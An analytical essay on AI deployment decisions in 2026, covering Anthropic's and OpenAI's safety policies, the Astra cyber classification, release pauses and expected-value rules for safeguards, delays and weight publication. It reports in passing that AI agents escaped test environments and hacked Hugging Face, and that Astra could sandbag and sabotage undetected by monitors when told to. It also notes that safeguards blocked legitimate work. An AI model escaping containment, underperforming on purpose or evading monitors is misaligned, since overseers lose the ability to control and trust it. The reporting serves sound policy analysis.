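On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. It said its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risk. The models passed most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to support a strong argument that the risk was high.

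Anthropic could deal with this uncertainty in its own products by adding safeguards. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous evidence was much less useful for that. The company expected later safeguards to be harder for one company to adopt alone. It cited a RAND report that described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

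The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. In the same case, it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded groups would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require much better security.

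The industry recommendation puts the burden of proof on developers, but Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies do not. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This is the rival scenario from the section on redescribing a choice, although Anthropic said it had not yet arisen. If Anthropic had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would delay development until it could make the strong argument itself.

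OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

### Weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic's new policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must say whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks, and explain why. This requirement is closer to an expected-value comparison than the earlier promise to keep risk below an acceptable level. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, expresses its main claims about misalignment in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so readers have to guess the probabilities.

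Anthropic may also argue that releasing a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If it relies on this argument when the risk across the industry is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the company's executives.

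Some worst-case reasoning remains in the thresholds. Version 3.4, the July update, covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also covers a doubling of the rate of AI progress. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally tripled in a year, together they would give a ninefold improvement, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold.

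A doubling counts if AI research tools were plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. If Anthropic is unsure whether AI caused the acceleration, that uncertainty counts toward crossing the threshold.

### OpenAI cannot rule out the worst for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

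OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Assuming the higher risk level was therefore more disruptive for Astra than for GPT-5. OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted its network access and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra whenever it was used with tools.

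OpenAI already had reason to worry about its controls. In an earlier test of hacking ability, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

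OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that a significant number of other jobs involving Astra were also waiting for better security. Monitoring took roughly 20% extra computing power on top of what the monitored models used to produce their output.

The monitoring system has its own tie-breaking rule. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

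### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

More tests settled the question in less than a month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the model met the Critical threshold. Experts had tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

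The automated evidence was less clear. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it may have remembered some answers from its training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw in one task, then recalled a different one and used that. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

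In an outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that the success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

OpenAI did not extend the Critical classification to biology, where it relied on indirect tests. Astra scored below the provisional threshold on each of the four tests then in use. On one, a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It acknowledged that the choice was difficult, so a score below the threshold is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem from the precise numbers.

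### Astra's release

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The Critical classification therefore determined which safeguards the model needed and did not prohibit its release.

At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders. The public version refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used separate classifiers, stricter limits on accounts it considered risky, and a monitor that could stop the model if it appeared to be acting without authorisation.

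OpenAI warned that these precautions would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including cyber defence and long jobs unrelated to security. It expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Some of the evidence about Astra's own behaviour was encouraging. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI later added a warning that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, especially since models can sometimes recognise a test.

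OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI released the model without resolving this problem, noting that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security restrictions.

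### The British test in December

The UK government's AI Security Institute later tested Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers had tried to make secure. Earlier hacking exercises often contained a planted way in, but this one did not. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version, broke into the network in all 12 attempts. The original GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

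The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team monitored the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, the Institute considered the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical classification.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that its results do not reflect public use, because the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The results support OpenAI's September judgement of what Astra can do. But the decision to release it also depended on whether the safeguards would hold, which the test did not measure.

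### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic has dealt with similar uncertainty by releasing the same model in two forms. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. When Fable's safeguards detected a risky request, a less capable model answered it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the company set these safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes for harmless requests.

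*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%. The company wanted to reduce false alarms, and it continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The earlier, broader safeguards had evidently restricted a good deal of work that Anthropic was willing to allow.

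Anthropic now calls its two biological and chemical thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model was CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

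Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reached the same judgement, partly because the model still had several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic described the safeguards on all these public models as "expanded". Its policy for CB-2 is to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, so a higher classification might have changed little for ordinary users.

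### Mythos 5.2 and the pause on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold either. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The evaluator METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could do AI research entirely by itself. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

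Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of both models on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic can therefore be cautious with unknown users without denying the same abilities to a laboratory it has checked.

Three weeks later Anthropic went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive announced that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until the filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. No particular incident prompted these decisions, and smaller-scale research continued.

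OpenAI had slowed work on Astra because of that model's test results. Anthropic's pause instead covers future models whose abilities nobody has measured yet, and their general release depends on better safeguards. Models already on the market are exempt, so Fable 5.2 remained available.

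## When is each rule defensible for AI deployment?

Expected value should decide whether to release an AI model whenever the plausible probabilities all favour the same option. A more cautious rule is useful only when they disagree, and even then it may cost more than it saves. Five questions help to judge whether such a rule is worth following:

1. How much worse is a mistaken permission than a mistaken restriction?
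2. Do the plausible probabilities really disagree about which option is best?
3. What does the precaution cost if the model is harmless?
4. Will delay bring information that could change the decision?
5. Will rivals undo the precaution?

Many experts think that mistakenly permitting an AI deployment could do great harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities if companies and governments took no new precautions. Even with practical precautions, they put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for five of the 24 risks.

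These figures average people's opinions, and the definition of catastrophe covers very different losses, including a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, $100 billion equals only 10,000 deaths. The figures also concern AI as a whole, so a developer cannot use them as the probability that a particular model is dangerous.

### Adding safeguards to a hosted model

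A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can change its safeguards or withdraw it at any time. In the release example, safeguards reduce the payoff by 20 if the model is harmless and prevent a loss of 800 if it is dangerous. Adding them therefore has the higher expected value when the probability of danger is above about 2.4%, and the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of that threshold. If the probability is really 1%, adding the safeguards gives up 11.8 in expected value, far less than the 144 given up by omitting them if it is really 20%.

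Real safeguards have often imposed fairly little burden and been easy to change. Anthropic, for example, loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters after two months. People could use the model in the meantime, so the precaution did not stop the company from learning.

Safeguards that block a lot of ordinary work can lead a cautious developer to release nothing. Suppose the lost work reduced the value of safeguarded release to 40 if the model was harmless. The expected value of safeguarded release would then be −8 at a 20% probability of danger, and both Γ-maximin and the two-step rule would select holding the model back.

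Rivals make safeguards less effective but still useful. If half the people who would misuse the model switched to a competitor's, the safeguards would prevent a loss of 400 instead of 800. They would then be worth adding if the probability of danger were above 4.8%.

### Delaying a release

Delaying a release is certain to lose some benefits, so it is justified only if it also brings some gain. Suppose that waiting a year reduces every benefit by 10%, and that tests during the year might settle whether the model is dangerous. If the probability of danger is 5%, releasing the model now with safeguards is worth 66.

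Waiting is worth 85.5 if the tests settle the question, because the developer can release a harmless model without safeguards and hold back a dangerous one. If they don't, the developer releases the model with safeguards a year late, which is worth 58.4. Waiting is better only if the tests have more than a 28% chance of settling the question. That threshold would be 12% if the probability of danger were 20%, and 99% if it were 1%.

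AI developers have had mixed results with such tests. OpenAI took less than a month to establish what Astra could do in cybersecurity, but the laboratory trial with 153 novices took much longer and left the biological risk unclear. A developer that delays a release should be able to name the test it is waiting for and the result that would change its decision.

Sunstein cites guidance for American regulators, in effect until 2023, that suggested deferring a decision while gathering better data but warned that delay has costs too. He points out that agencies will probably be unable to calculate the costs and benefits of waiting, because they lack the information they would be waiting for.

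### How much time does a slowdown buy?

Anthropic's six-week training delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days. The group considers this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

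Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's model. They say the delay would be short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

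In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stronger measure, a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate how the cap would affect the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
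| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they do not confirm one another.

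However, the delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, not to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to projects such as alignment. Even if they stayed for only six weeks, they would do more than 11 person-years of work. The value of the delay depends mostly on what they achieve.

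*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But if the delay sets back Anthropic's capabilities by only a few days, the company loses little of its lead.

A longer slowdown would give rivals more time to catch up. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed of development to how well security and institutions are coping, but says nobody has yet worked out what this would mean in practice.

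*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to use in training their own and less advanced research to steal. This would reduce what rivals gained from a slowdown, but they could still make progress on their own.

### Publishing weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run the model privately and try to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies. Publication also benefits researchers, who can study the model, and companies, which can adapt it without sending their data to the developer.

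Suppose publishing the weights is worth 110 if the model is harmless and −2000 if it is dangerous. Hosting it with safeguards is worth 80 or −200, as before. Publishing gains an extra 30 in the first case and loses an extra 1800 in the second, so it has the higher expected value only if the probability of danger is below about 1.6%. Because the range of 1% to 20% includes that threshold, expected value doesn't settle the choice.

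The developer can often do better by hosting the model for a year and publishing the weights only if no danger appears. Suppose this plan is worth 105 if the model is harmless and −200 if it is dangerous. Immediate publication is better only if the probability of danger is below about 0.3%, so waiting has the higher expected value throughout the range. The developer does not need a cautious tie-breaking rule, because hosting the model provides information and preserves most of the benefit.

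This argument is weaker if hosted use reveals little about what people could do without the safeguards. If a year of hosting exposed only one dangerous model in ten, the threshold would rise to 2.7%, and the plausible probabilities would again fall on both sides of it.

Rivals' releases can also change the answer. If similar weights were already public, publishing this model might add only 100 to the damage. An extra benefit of 30 would then justify publication at any probability below 23%. But the existing weights would probably also make another set less useful. If the extra benefit fell to 5, the threshold would be 4.8%, which is back inside the range. A developer that cites its rivals' weights must therefore count their effect on both the benefits and the harm.

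### How AI differs from drugs and chemicals

Unlike a new drug, which a company tests on patients with a particular disease, a general-purpose AI model has no fixed use, so it is harder to say what a successful test would show. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary.

Chemicals also have many uses, but toxicologists can measure how poisonous a chemical is and regulators can then limit exposure to it. The closest equivalent for AI is to test for dangerous capabilities and then limit who can use them. This is less reliable, because a model's capabilities also depend on the user's skill and the tools connected to the model.

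AI models also change faster than drugs. A drug stays the same for decades, so a long trial remains useful, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months in 2026. It had already found in 2024 that testing every three months left too little time for thorough work, and had changed the interval to six months. Evidence that an old model lacked a dangerous ability may not apply to its successor, though evidence that the old model was dangerous often will.

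AI also differs from drugs in who gets hurt. Patients receive most of a drug's benefits and suffer most of its side effects, and they can consent to the risk. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used the model. AI is more like a polluting chemical in this respect.

The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted considered users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and public authorities most responsible for addressing those risks. A developer that bears only part of the loss will accept more risk than society should. This is a reason for outsiders to set the standard, even if they use expected value to do so.

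### Can a regulator try out a general-purpose model?

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months. Britain's medicines regulator runs one for AI medical devices. Kaivanto explains sandboxes with his system of red, amber and green lights. Limiting a trial's scale and duration keeps the possible losses small, so the product stays in the amber zone while the company and the regulator learn how large a loss each mistake would cause.

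He argues that this approach does not suit general-purpose models. It requires the regulator to list the possible interventions and estimate the consequences of each mistake, which is feasible for a tool with a known application. But careless, well-behaved and malicious people can all use a general-purpose model in ways that nobody can list in advance. People can also run some models on their own computers, and such models spread easily across borders. Since nobody can identify the consequences of mistakes, the regulator cannot tell whether the sandbox has kept them within bounds.

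The same difficulty affects calculations of the total expected value of releasing a model. But a choice between two versions of the same model depends only on the uses that differ between them. If a filter blocks questions about dangerous viruses, a regulator can compare the research it would obstruct with the misuse it would prevent, without valuing everything else the model does. Kaivanto's argument is therefore stronger against declaring a whole model safe than against deciding on a particular safeguard.

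### The case for permission by default

Supporters of the innovation principle want regulators to pay more attention to the innovation their restrictions prevent. A European industry group has promoted the principle since 2013, asking EU institutions to assess and address how every proposal affects innovation. Kaivanto sees no conflict between a modest version of this idea and a weak precautionary principle such as the Rio Declaration's, because both require regulators to consider the losses from each kind of mistake, as expected value reasoning also does.

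A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. In a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. They drew on Adam Thierer's defence of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may experiment with new technologies and society can deal with any problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

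Allowing deployment unless someone makes the case for restriction is a sensible default when harms are limited and appear early enough to correct, as with many uses of a hosted model. Regulators may also learn little about a product that nobody can use. But it is a poor rule for publishing weights, because some problems cannot be corrected later. It also puts the burden of proof on outsiders when the developer has most of the evidence. The benefits of an unreleased model are predictions too, so calling them concrete and the harms speculative assumes part of what has to be shown.

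### Weighing growth against catastrophe

Some economists have calculated how much catastrophic risk the benefits of AI could justify. Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers a technology that increases consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction. People can stop using it at any time and keep the consumption they have reached. They should stop when:

Value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

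The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side starts at about 6 and rises as people become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. How quickly it rises depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion that Gollier and colleagues also used:

| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
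| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Reasonable people could therefore agree on the risk and still disagree greatly about how much of it to accept. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

The model assumes that people know the annual risk. With γ at 2, they should use the technology for about 27 years if the risk is 0.1% a year, but not at all if it is 2%. If the evidence is consistent with both figures, the calculation alone cannot determine whether to use the technology.

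Acemoglu and Lensman model gradual adoption and find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the damage from misuse is large and increases with the technology's productivity. They also find that regulating every sector identically is generally not enough, which supports stricter rules for more dangerous uses.

Writers on the forum LessWrong disagreed in November 2026 about whether a mistaken restriction on AI would be permanent. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) argued that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little, and that people would resume a valuable technology after a halt. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argued that a pause would probably frighten investors and cause a long slump in AI, and that never developing superintelligence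 would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

Suppose a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as never developing the technology. Ignoring its other downsides, a pause that reduced the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points would be worthwhile if it had less than a 20% chance of becoming permanent. The argument about investors shows that development could be slow to restart, but not that it would never restart, since wolajacy expects computer hardware to keep improving.

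### The verdicts

| Rule | Adding safeguards to a hosted model | Delaying a release | Withholding weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Not defensible, because it would hold the model back | Not defensible, because the delay might never end | Defensible only if hosting keeps nearly all the benefit |
| Precautionary principle | Defensible if the safeguards are cheap and easy to change | Defensible for a fixed period, with a test that could change the decision | Defensible unless similar weights are already public |
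| Burden of proof on the developer | Defensible as a duty to test and publish the results | Defensible if a safe model could meet the standard and rivals face it too | Defensible, with a stricter standard than for hosting |

Maximin is the hardest rule to defend. It would hold back even a hosted model with good safeguards and extend any delay until tests had ruled out every danger.

Withholding weights comes closest to meeting Rawls's conditions for using maximin. If hosting the model provides nearly all the benefit and publishing the weights might be disastrous, people may care little about the extra benefit of publishing. But this argument applies only when publishing and hosting are the only options. If the developer can also choose not to release the model at all, maximin favors that instead.

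A precautionary principle is more defensible if it covers only serious harms with a plausible cause and breaks ties after an expected-value comparison, as the two-step rule does. When applied to safeguards in the release example, it does at most 11.8 worse than the best-informed expected-value decision. When applied to a delay, it needs an end date, or every inconclusive test will become a reason for another delay.

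Two groups that advise the European Commission took a similar position in November 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends letting lower-risk uses progress faster and requiring stronger testing and safeguards for deployments that would be hard to reverse.

Unlike the other rules, a burden of proof gives the developer a reason to produce evidence. Amodei now wants the law to require companies to assess risks and government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, and to let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further and propose an international agreement to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, while keeping today's safe applications available.

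In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to making each deployment depend on a convincing argument for safety. Nobody yet knows how to make such an argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy commercial pressure, and might officially approve dangerous models. The rule could also take effect too late, since thieves can steal a company's research even if it never deploys the model.

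This is a strong objection to requiring proof of safety for every release. If no model could meet the standard, the rule would be a ban, and if auditors lowered the standard to let models through, the rule would offer little protection. The objection is much weaker against requiring developers to run specified tests and publish the results, which they can already do. It is also weaker against requiring proof only before model weights are released, because a developer that fails to meet the standard can still offer the model as a hosted service.

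The burden also works better if competitors share it. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It would delay development and deployment for as long as that took. A national law could impose the same duty on every company in one country, but Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. A slowdown that long would require an international agreement, and the parties would not trust one another, so they would need a way to verify compliance.
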